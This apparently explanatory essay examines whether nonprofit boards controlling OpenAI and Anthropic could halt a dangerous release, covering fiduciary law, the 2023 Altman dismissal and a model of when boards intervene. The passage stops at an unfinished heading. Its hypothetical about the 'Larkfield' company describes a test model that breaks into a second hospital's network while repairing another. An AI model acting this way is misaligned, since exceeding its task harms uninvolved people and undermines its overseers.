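# Whether an AI lab's governing nonprofit can be relied on to override profit in a safety emergency

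## What is a governing nonprofit, and what would an override involve?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raise very large sums from investors who expect a return. Each company also has a governing body, which is a nonprofit board, committee or trust that holds power over the company on behalf of a public mission. The founders thought that advanced AI could do grave harm, and that a business that has to earn money might carry on when it should stop. The governing body exists largely to step in when that happens. An override is a binding decision by the governing body to stop, delay or change what the company is doing, against the company's commercial interest.

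### How a nonprofit controls a company

A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no owners to receive its profits, so whatever it earns goes toward its purpose. It can still control an ordinary business, usually in one of three ways.

The first power is to choose the directors. A company's board hires and fires the chief executive, so whoever picks the board ultimately controls the company, though slowly. In a typical start-up the investors hold this power. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms take board seats and often a majority of the votes. At OpenAI a nonprofit holds it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. This power is hard to use quickly. To stop a launch that is days away, a nonprofit has to persuade the existing directors or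 find new ones, who must then instruct managers they have just met.

A veto over named decisions is quicker, but it covers only those decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and former OpenAI staff, explains that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release.

A nonprofit can also rely on a contract in which the company promises not to do certain things without the nonprofit's approval. The contract can cover anything the two sides agree to. But if the company breaks it, the nonprofit has to get a judge to intervene before the harm is done, because money damages awarded a year later wouldn't undo the release of a model on the internet.

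### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors are fiduciaries, which means they have a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation and its purpose. Justia's *Non-Profit Governance & Board Member Legal Duties* also lists a duty of obedience for nonprofit directors, which requires them to keep to the mission and the bylaws. The duties sound much the same for a charity and a company, but the directors of each must be loyal to different things.

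Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, may consider other people's interests only so far as this helps the stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A director can still argue for protecting the public on the grounds that a disaster would ruin the stockholders too, but this argument fails when only the public is at risk and the company stands to profit. Anthropic's account of its own trust adds that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors.

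A charity's directors have no stockholders to satisfy. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the leading Delaware case, the state's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The state attorney general can enforce this duty on the public's behalf. An act that plainly threatens the charity's goals is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. If the charity's purpose is safe AI, lost profit is not in itself a reason to allow a dangerous release.

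The facts of the case are less encouraging. Fred Kirby had spent eleven years as the sole member of his family's foundation, although its certificate required three members. He then secretly made his wife and children members and removed his siblings from the board. The siblings sued, but the court left him in place because they had not proved that the foundation lost money or that he gained any. The court added that judges do not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions if they are valid on their face. So a charity's board is well protected legally if it wants to override, but it also has little to fear if it would rather not, unless its failure is flagrant.

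The public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between the two. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are now PBCs. A PBC is a for-profit company, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. If the directors get the balance wrong, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue, not the public. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

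The first Delaware ruling on these duties came only in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) reports that the judge dismissed claims against directors who had approved a financing that could raise investors' stake in a PBC from about 25% to nearly 85%. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies the law unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The dispute did not involve safety, but the same rule would probably protect a PBC board that withdrew a dangerous model at great expense, and it would give nearly as much protection to a board that released the model.

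### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no company attached. Its founding statement, OpenAI (2015), explained that research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" could better serve people at large. Sam Altman, one of the founders, was also worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI company. He wrote in a 2015 email that someone other than Google should develop the technology first, and that it could belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit". The email appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter asking two attorneys general to preserve the nonprofit's control.

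Backers had pledged $1 billion in 2015, but donations came to $130.5 million by the letter's count, and by 2019 OpenAI wanted billions for computing power. To raise it, OpenAI created a limited partnership, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. In a limited partnership, the limited partners put in money and the general partner runs the business. Investors and employees were the limited partners and the nonprofit was the general partner, so on paper the nonprofit's board could direct the company itself, without having to veto its decisions or replace anyone.

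The first investors could get back at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed a document accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

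OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained the cap as a way to remove the incentive to chase unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophic. The cap was a weak restraint on any particular release, because an investor who had put in $10 million could still collect $1 billion and so had every reason to want the next product out on time. In an emergency, the nonprofit's control and the voting rule would have mattered far more than the cap.

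Altman, by then chief executive, told Congress in May 2023 that these arrangements kept OpenAI to its mission. Six months later the nonprofit's board dismissed him. A restructuring in October 2025 turned the company into a public benefit corporation, removed the profit caps and left the nonprofit with narrower powers.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serves the same purpose, though it is not a nonprofit. Its trustees, who have no stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of the company's board. Most of the other large developers have no such body. Not for Private Gain quotes a court filing in which OpenAI, then arguing for a change in its own structure, complained that every significant competitor had "a familiar corporate structure". That description fits Google and Meta, listed companies with no charity or trust above their boards, but it hardly fits Anthropic. Fan and Nguyen trace the original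 structure of Elon Musk's xAI to safety concerns as well, but there is no public sign of an independent body that could overrule him.

### What a governing body might have to order

A safety emergency is a situation in which serious harm may follow within days or weeks and the safe course is commercially costly. It takes both. Without the deadline a board can commission a study and meet again next quarter, and without the cost management has little reason to resist. The possible overrides, roughly from cheapest to dearest, are these:

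- asking for more tests, which takes staff time and perhaps a few days
- delaying a release, which costs sales and may hand the lead to a rival
- withdrawing a model already in use, when customers have built their own products on it
- pausing training, which leaves expensive computers idle and pushes back the next model
- dismissing the chief executive, with the risk that staff and investors follow
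- giving up the race and helping a competitor

The order is loose, since a week's pause in training may well cost less than withdrawing the main product.

OpenAI promised the last of these in its 2018 Charter. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The aim was to avoid a late race with no time for precautions. The wording leaves a lot open, especially who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, so managers who wanted to keep competing could always say the rival fell short.

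The promise's standing is now uncertain. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the new company adopt the Charter in 2025, but *Not For Private Gain* notes that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*, writing instead that OpenAI expects at times to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026 with the promise in it, so Euronews (2026) read too much into the omission when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Still, a chief executive who leaves a promise out of his principles is unlikely to invoke it unprompted, so the governing body would probably have to invoke it.

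### The six steps

Suppose a charity called the Larkfield Foundation, with seven part-time directors, controls a company called Larkfield AI and can veto its releases. The company plans to launch a model on Thursday, and a $400 million contract depends on meeting that date. On the Friday before, a tester finds that when the model was told to repair one hospital's network, it broke into another hospital's in two out of forty runs. The chief executive thinks a filter will fix the problem. An override would now require six steps.

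1. *The body learns of the danger.* The tester tells her manager, who gives it one line on page 31 of the launch summary. The foundation finds out because one director reads that far on Sunday and rings the tester.
2. *It judges the danger correctly.* The company's engineers say that the test was badly built, and they could be right. The directors have no engineers of their own, so they hire an outside expert, who repeats the test with the filter on and sees the break-in again.
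3. *It votes to act.* Two directors also sit on the company's board and want to launch. A third expects a rival to release something worse the same week. On Wednesday the foundation votes four to three to stop.
4. *It gives an order it has power to give.* Thirty customers already have the model in a preview, and the company's lawyers say that a preview is not a release. The directors block Thursday's launch and leave the preview alone.
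5. *The company obeys.* Engineers could put out a slightly smaller version under another name. They don't, because the head of infrastructure, who controls the servers, sides with the foundation.
6. *Nobody reverses the order or replaces the body.* The customer cancels, investors call for new directors, and half the staff sign a letter. Within three weeks two of the four directors who voted to stop have resigned. Their successors lift the order, though nobody has fixed the model.

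Larkfield's directors more or less completed five of the six steps, and the model was still released. An override fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. As an illustration, if a governing body has a 90% chance of passing each step, given that it has passed the ones before, it completes all six with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%. To reach 90% overall, it needs about 98% at every step. Resolving the legal question alone, so that step four is certain to succeed, raises the overall chance from 53% to 59%.

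The steps also affect each other. For example, directors who expect to lose their seats at step six may never call the vote at step three.

### When management stops by itself

Now suppose that Larkfield's chief executive reads the tester's report on Friday and postpones the launch herself. The hospitals are just as safe, and the newspapers may well run the same headline about a company that put safety first. She may have acted from conscience, from fear of lawsuits, or because the product wasn't ready. Her decision is evidence about management, but it doesn't show whether the foundation could have stopped her if she had wanted to launch. The foundation's power is tested only when it imposes a pause that management opposes.

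A governing body may be effective without ever voting, because a chief executive may postpone a plan she expects it to veto, to avoid a conflict. Anthropic describes its trust in a similar way, saying that directors who answer to the trust have a reason to weigh the public's interest before anyone intervenes. This is plausible but very hard to check from outside, because a chief executive who fears her board looks the same as one who is cautious by nature. It would help to know whether management first argued for going ahead, and what the directors had asked for before management changed its mind.

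The threat of a veto also works only while people inside the company believe that an order would not be reversed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and he was back in five days, which gave staff and investors some evidence that the board's orders could be reversed.

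## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three more directors had left earlier that year, and Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reports that the board couldn't agree on replacements.

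Those departures made the dismissal possible. Sutskever later testified that he had considered it for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to Marketing AI Institute's account of his deposition, Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

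Much of the detailed evidence about what followed comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission. A jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document on Thursday 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

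### From Friday to Wednesday

The board announced its decision on Friday 17 November. OpenAI's statement (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work. It gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of the director of research. McCauley testified that she had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

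Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards. He called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city", Courthouse News reports in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had reportedly finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of the staff, according to The American Bazaar.

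By Saturday the press was reporting that the board wanted Altman back. The directors also spoke with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that Anthropic soon raised practical obstacles.

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This was at least a legitimate position for a charity's director, though a director of an ordinary company could hardly take it. Sutskever thought Toner's claim could be true in extreme circumstances, but definitely not in these.

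On Sunday the talks about Altman's return broke down. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days earlier, had been trying to rehire him, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. They issued a second statement defending Altman's dismissal and saying his lack of transparency had undermined their supervision of the company. Murati apparently refused to sign it. Late that night Altman agreed to join Microsoft, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

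In a letter that appeared on Monday 20 November, employees told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that they bring back Altman and Brockman, appoint two new lead independent directors and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees. Tech Monitor (2023) reported 505 signatures from a staff of 700 early on, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. Murati's name was first on the list, and Sutskever also signed, three days after he and the other directors had announced the dismissal.

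Employees also had money at stake, because a sale of their shares to outside investors was pending. The sale went ahead after Altman returned. The letter doesn't show how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because everyone else was signing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

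The board gave way on Tuesday 21 November, and OpenAI announced an agreement in principle that night. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter whom employees had asked for in their letter, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. The agreement also provided for an independent investigation. Fortune (2023) dates the formal reinstatement to 29 November.

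### The investigation and the conflicting accounts

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and in December chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it (OpenAI, 2023). Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

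The review warrants caution because both men who commissioned it owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. Still, some of the findings favour the old board. WilmerHale accepted that the directors' public statement had described their reasons accurately, although Altman's supporters had spent a weekend attacking it.

Toner and McCauley have said that Altman kept information from the board. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Toner first learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. At the trial, she said this hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board not being very well informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed,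 and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Altman disputes this. California Insider reports that he told the jury he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings.

The witnesses also disagree about several other points:

- *Whether the board wanted Altman back over the weekend.* Altman believed that the directors had been telling him so. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted him that they were convinced he had to go. Both may be right, since Altman's texts also describe D'Angelo trying to get the other directors to agree to a new arrangement.
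- *What Microsoft asked for.* McCauley testified that Nadella seemed to want the old leadership restored. Nadella denied that he had demanded it, according to People Matters.
- *Who wanted the merger with Anthropic.* Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive director and the others as at least not opposed. Toner replied in public that she hadn't arranged the call and that he was wrong about the others' support.
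- *How large a part Murati played.* In early 2024 she strongly denied press claims that she had helped to drive the dismissal, as the newsletter thezvi noted at the time. Toner testified that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had materially advanced the board's own.

### Was the nonprofit's power empty?

Those who doubt that the nonprofit can override profit can point out that the board used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and lost within five days. The employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft made the threat believable by offering them jobs doing much the same work under the same boss. No court ordered the directors out. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an intimidation tactic.

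After Altman's dismissal was reversed, three of the four directors who had voted for it gave up their seats. The jury in Musk's lawsuit saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors. Musk's lawyer suggested to Altman that he had made his return conditional on a new board that Nadella approved of. Altman answered that he had come back at the board's invitation. Even if Altman's account is right, he and the head of OpenAI's largest investor were discussing who should sit on a board that was supposed to be independent of them both.

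However, nobody outside the board could remove the directors, so Altman's side had to bargain with them. Altman's side first asked every director to resign. Platformer reports that by holding out for a few days, the board kept D'Angelo's seat, gained a say in choosing the new members and secured the investigation. Altman also had to return without a board seat. He would hardly have accepted these terms if the board's legal power had given it no leverage, but that leverage was not enough to keep his dismissal in force.

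### Would better preparation have saved the decision?

Plenty of evidence suggests that the board prepared badly. WilmerHale found that it had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. His memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about contacting them.

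Choosing Murati as interim chief executive was probably the board's most damaging mistake. The board dismissed Altman partly because of her complaints and then put her in charge, apparently without making sure that she would defend the decision. According to Toner, Murati was willing to serve only if the board could make the decision legitimate, which Toner thought only Murati's support could do. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize that ...". If Murati had told the staff on Friday what she had told the directors, the weekend might have gone differently.

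But a fuller explanation might not have been enough. Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the case against Altman, and both still signed the letter. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His reason, like Campbell's, didn't depend on Altman being honest. Once people believed that their colleagues would leave, supporting the board meant helping it govern a company with almost no staff.

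Preparation was also risky, because the most useful people to warn were Microsoft and the senior managers, and any of them might have told Altman. Sutskever kept his memo secret because he feared such a leak. A board can reduce this risk by agreeing on a successor early and having its full reasons ready to publish on the day of the dismissal. OpenAI's board did neither properly, so it is largely to blame for being badly prepared. But it's much less clear that a well-prepared board would have won when a rival employer was offering every member of staff a job.

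### Was it a dispute about candour or about safety?

The dismissal doesn't appear to have been a response to a safety emergency. The board mentioned no danger in its statement, nobody had a deadline to meet, and the directors didn't order the company to delay or withdraw any model. Toner testified that they acted on a pattern of behaviour and that there was "no one single cause". Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related".

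It's doubtful that the dismissal began as an attempt to override profit, since WilmerHale found that the directors expected it to ease the company's management problems. They had to choose between their decision and the survival of the business only after the staff and Microsoft reacted. A board that expected a fight over a dangerous model would at least know the risk to the business before it acted.

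The directors' complaints did involve safety, however. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department saw no need for OpenAI's safety board to review a new model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's memos alleged that Altman had deceived executives and directors about safety procedures, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that no board in this position could accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely claiming it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe.

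This evidence has weaknesses. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer, who was giving his opinion on facts they still had to prove. Sutskever admitted he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, because he had relied on what Murati told him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". None of the testimony identifies imminent harm.

The third reading is right about what kind of dispute this was, but the episode is still relevant to an emergency. McCauley thought the stakes for safety were about to get much higher, and a board that can't believe its chief executive about a safety review may not find out about an emergency in time. The episode is also good evidence of what employees and a large investor can do to a board after it has voted. Most of them opposed the dismissal without knowing the reasons for it.

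A real emergency could go better for the board. Employees who had seen a dangerous test result might support an order to delay the model, and a delay threatens fewer careers than the loss of a chief executive. The 2023 episode can't show how much difference this would make, because the board never told employees about a danger they could weigh against their jobs.

### Where the six steps broke down

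The board barely managed the first step, learning of the problem. It depended on two senior insiders, Murati and Sutskever, who were willing to talk, and Murati passed her evidence through Sutskever. No regular channel would have brought the directors the same information if those two had kept quiet.

The second step is judging the problem correctly, and whether the directors did so is still disputed. They may well have been right about Altman, but they relied on screenshots and second-hand reports and never heard his side. The equivalent in a safety emergency would be stopping a launch on the basis of one tester's notes without repeating the test. That might be the right decision, but the directors would struggle to defend it afterward.

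The directors completed the third and fourth steps. Four of the six voted to dismiss the chief executive, which was a majority only because three other seats were empty, and WilmerHale confirmed that the decision was within their powers. A lack of legal authority therefore doesn't explain what went wrong in 2023.

The override broke down at the fifth step, obedience. The company carried out the order in the narrow sense that Altman lost his job on Friday. But within two days the interim chief executive was working to undo the dismissal, and by Monday night almost the entire staff had threatened to leave. The sixth step then failed completely. The directors reversed their decision, and most of them left the board, so they could not make another.

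### The board after November 2023

The new board began with Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. In March 2024, on the day it released the summary of WilmerHale's findings, OpenAI added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman returned to the board the same day, less than four months after the agreement that had kept him off it. The board also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and tightened its policy on conflicts of interest. The hotline could help in a safety emergency, since it lets employees report a danger without going through a senior colleague.

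The new directors knew much more about running large organisations than the old ones, and some of them knew how to handle a crisis. Campbell worried that they didn't have "the same kind of safety experience". A board like this would probably plan and explain a dismissal better, but it might need more convincing that a model was dangerous.

Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By May 2026 the nonprofit's board had eight members, including Altman. All except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control.

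## Why might a board with full legal power fail to use it?

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back. Directors who expect their order to be reversed like this have a reason not to give it. So a board can believe a warning and have all the power it needs to act, but still do nothing.

### A rule for when to halt

Suppose a board weighs the cost of stopping against the harm it expects to prevent. It then halts only if

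p × q × H > C

where p is the chance that the danger is real, q is the chance that the order holds and averts the harm, H is the harm and C is the cost of halting. H and C have to be in the same units, say millions of dollars, which is already a stretch if the harm is people dying.

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous (p = 0.1), with H = 1,000 and C = 50. If the directors are confident that their order will hold and work (q = 0.9), pqH is 90, which is more than C, so they halt. If q is 0.3, pqH is 30 and they don't. The danger is the same in both cases, and the directors may be equally worried about it. With these numbers, they halt only if q is above 0.5.

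Two doubts lower q. The company might not obey the order for long, and somebody else might cause the harm anyway. If the directors put the chance that the order holds at 60%, and the chance that it then averts the harm at 50%, q is 0.3. Making obedience certain would raise q only to 0.5, which still isn't quite enough.

One simplification in the rule is that it gives the board only two choices, when directors could usually order more tests first. Suppose a week's delay for tests costs 5 and settles whether the danger is real. There is a one in ten chance that it is, in which case halting is worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 50 = 250 even to the pessimistic board. The tests are therefore worth 0.1 × 250 = 25 on average, against a cost of 5. So directors who wouldn't halt outright should still order the tests, provided that management will accept a week's delay and the harm doesn't arrive during it.

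The rule also treats C as fixed and ignores what happens after a failed order. If staff force the directors to lift a pause after five days, the company loses five days of work, but the directors may lose their seats, and nobody will take their next order as seriously. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn of "double trouble", in which the guardians of a mission harm investors and also set back the mission. They count OpenAI as an example, partly because some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Those researchers may have left for other reasons, but a director who finds the argument plausible has another reason to hesitate before ordering a pause.

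Finally, some directors would refuse to make this calculation. They might think a company must not release a model it believes could kill people, whatever it would lose by holding back and whatever its rivals do. The rule describes boards that make the calculation, and most boards of large companies probably do.

### What the directors get to hear

Part-time directors can't test a model themselves, so their estimate of p depends on what managers tell them. Suppose the true chance of danger is 0.1, but the launch summary describes the bad test result as a fault engineers have since fixed, and the directors put the chance at 0.02. Even with q = 0.9 they get 18, so they allow the launch, though nobody has defied them and the minutes will show that they considered the risk.

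The same managers estimate C, and they have a strong incentive to overestimate it. In 2023, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman. They may have been right, but the directors had no independent way to check.

In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024), Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz put directors' lack of information at the centre of the 2023 dispute. A charity's directors can't tell whether a subsidiary is serving the charity's purpose if they can't find out what it is doing. On the facts then public, the three writers thought the directors who dismissed Altman had acted responsibly, whether or not their judgement of him was correct. They also thought he had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that "he was in charge and not the board". The paper was written within weeks of the events and relies largely on press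 reports.

Distance from the company also makes it harder for directors to predict how people will react to an order. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) suggests, while noting that it "can only speculate", that OpenAI's board was too far from daily work to sense the mood of the employees and Microsoft. Sutskever's testimony that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly fits this suggestion well. A board that misjudges the mood will set q too high and issue an order that fails, and a board that has seen this happen may then set q too low and issue no order.

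### Directors with two loyalties

Nearly all the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. Serving on both boards helps them learn more about the company, but it also gives them a loyalty to the company alongside their loyalty to the nonprofit.

A nonprofit's directors may be reluctant to stop a launch if they also sit on the company's board. For example, a director might approve a company budget in March that depends on a launch in June. In June she has to judge, as a director of the charity, whether that launch is too dangerous. Her lawyers can tell her which duty applies to which vote, but stopping the launch would still wreck a plan she approved, and she would have to explain the decision to a company board with mostly the same members as the charity's.

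Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* doubt that essentially the same board can both serve a charitable mission and maximise a company's profits. Fried and Reiter instead see the overlap as the charity using its power of appointment to put its own people in charge of the company. They add that the company's directors must ignore the investors entirely on safety matters, so the two legal duties shouldn't conflict in an emergency.

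When the charity and the company share directors, a determined charity can act faster because it has no second board to persuade. But if the directors are reluctant to act, or have convinced themselves that the launch should go ahead, no separate group can challenge them. The overlap makes the board's decisions depend even more on who the directors are.

### How a board changes

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, consider a founder who wants her company to keep behaving well after she gives up control. She could appoint like-minded directors and let them choose their own successors. Hart and Zingales think this usually works in charitable foundations, despite exceptions such as the Ford Foundation, because a foundation mostly decides who should get money, and taste matters more than competence in that decision. It works less well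 in companies, where the same arrangement keeps bad managers in their jobs.

A charity that controls an AI company needs directors who care about the mission and can also supervise an enormous business. Business experience is much easier to see on a CV than commitment to the mission. Suppose five of a board's seven directors would put safety first. Two of them retire, and the board replaces them with experienced executives who would give more weight to the business. Each appointment is sensible, but together they leave only three directors who would put safety first, so the majority has shifted even though no director has changed her mind.

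Investors can speed this up. Fan and Nguyen describe how a start-up that misses its targets may have to accept a board controlled by new investors to raise more money. A charity with the sole right to appoint directors can refuse, but it may then have to do without the money.

Most of the change in OpenAI's board came at once, in the agreement that ended the 2023 crisis. Aprill and colleagues doubted whether the new board could or would want to advance the charity's purpose, because they presumed the new directors were friendlier to Altman and to the employees' interests. But a business background is weak evidence of how a director will vote on a dangerous model. For example, a director who has been through a product recall may be quicker to order one than a researcher who hasn't.

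### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to abandon their scruples even when most of their owners would rather keep them. Their explanation starts with a company that can make $100 cleanly, or $150 in a way that causes $60 of pollution damage. The dirty method adds only $50 of profit, so society is worse off overall. A shareholder who counts the damage at a fraction λ of its full value votes for the clean method if λ × 60 > 50, that is, if λ > 5/6.

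Suppose most shareholders feel that strongly, so the company is clean and its shares are worth $100 in total. A buyer who cares only about money offers $120. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision almost certainly won't settle the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for the pollution. She also knows that if she refuses and the bid succeeds, the buyer can force her out and pay her less. So she sells, and so does everyone else. The buyer switches to the dirty method, which makes the company worth $150, and gains $30. A well-meaning buyer won't do the reverse, because he would have to pay $150 for a company that will earn $100 once it is clean.

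The model concerns listed companies, and Hart and Zingales accept that changes in American law and takeover defences have made such bids much harder. They think some drift persists anyway, because many boards wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise share value. The fraction λ can also be applied to the rule for halting. A board that counts harm to the public at half its value (λ = 0.5) compares 0.5 × 90 = 45 with a cost of 50, so it does not halt, even when it is confident of being obeyed.

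Nobody can take over OpenAI in this way while the nonprofit appoints its directors. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against ordinary shareholders, who were never much of a threat. It argues that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a stake in future profits and also provide something the company can't do without.

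Employees who earn only a salary have little to gain from a risky release and could lose their jobs if it goes badly, but those who own shares can profit from one. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion about a year earlier. Outside investors had considered valuing those shares at zero after Altman's dismissal. Suppliers can also have leverage over a lab. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Anthropic may be similarly exposed because it has taken very large investments from Google and Amazon.

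Under the rule, the threat of a walkout weakens the case for intervening by both raising C and lowering q. If C rises from 50 to 80 and q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the board compares 60 with 80 and does not intervene.

The chapter explains how employees and suppliers can defeat a board, but it explains less well why they would want to. At least one of OpenAI's safety staff signed the 2023 letter because she feared Microsoft would be less careful. Employees with shares also have a lot to lose from a disaster, though a board can't count on their support when it votes.

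According to a review on Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Tallarita observes in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and his team amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A charity can restrict what its company does, but it can't stop the people who know how to build its models from building them elsewhere. Tallarita also expects that a company with a ban on pursuing profit that had no loopholes would struggle to compete for funding with rivals that had looser rules.

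OpenAI's fundraising gives this some support. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* reports that in late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. Keeping the old structure would therefore have been expensive even without an emergency. The pressure had limits, though, since the nonprofit gave up the caps but kept control. Tallarita thinks governance can help for a while but, as quoted by Board Agenda, "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

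### If a rival carries on

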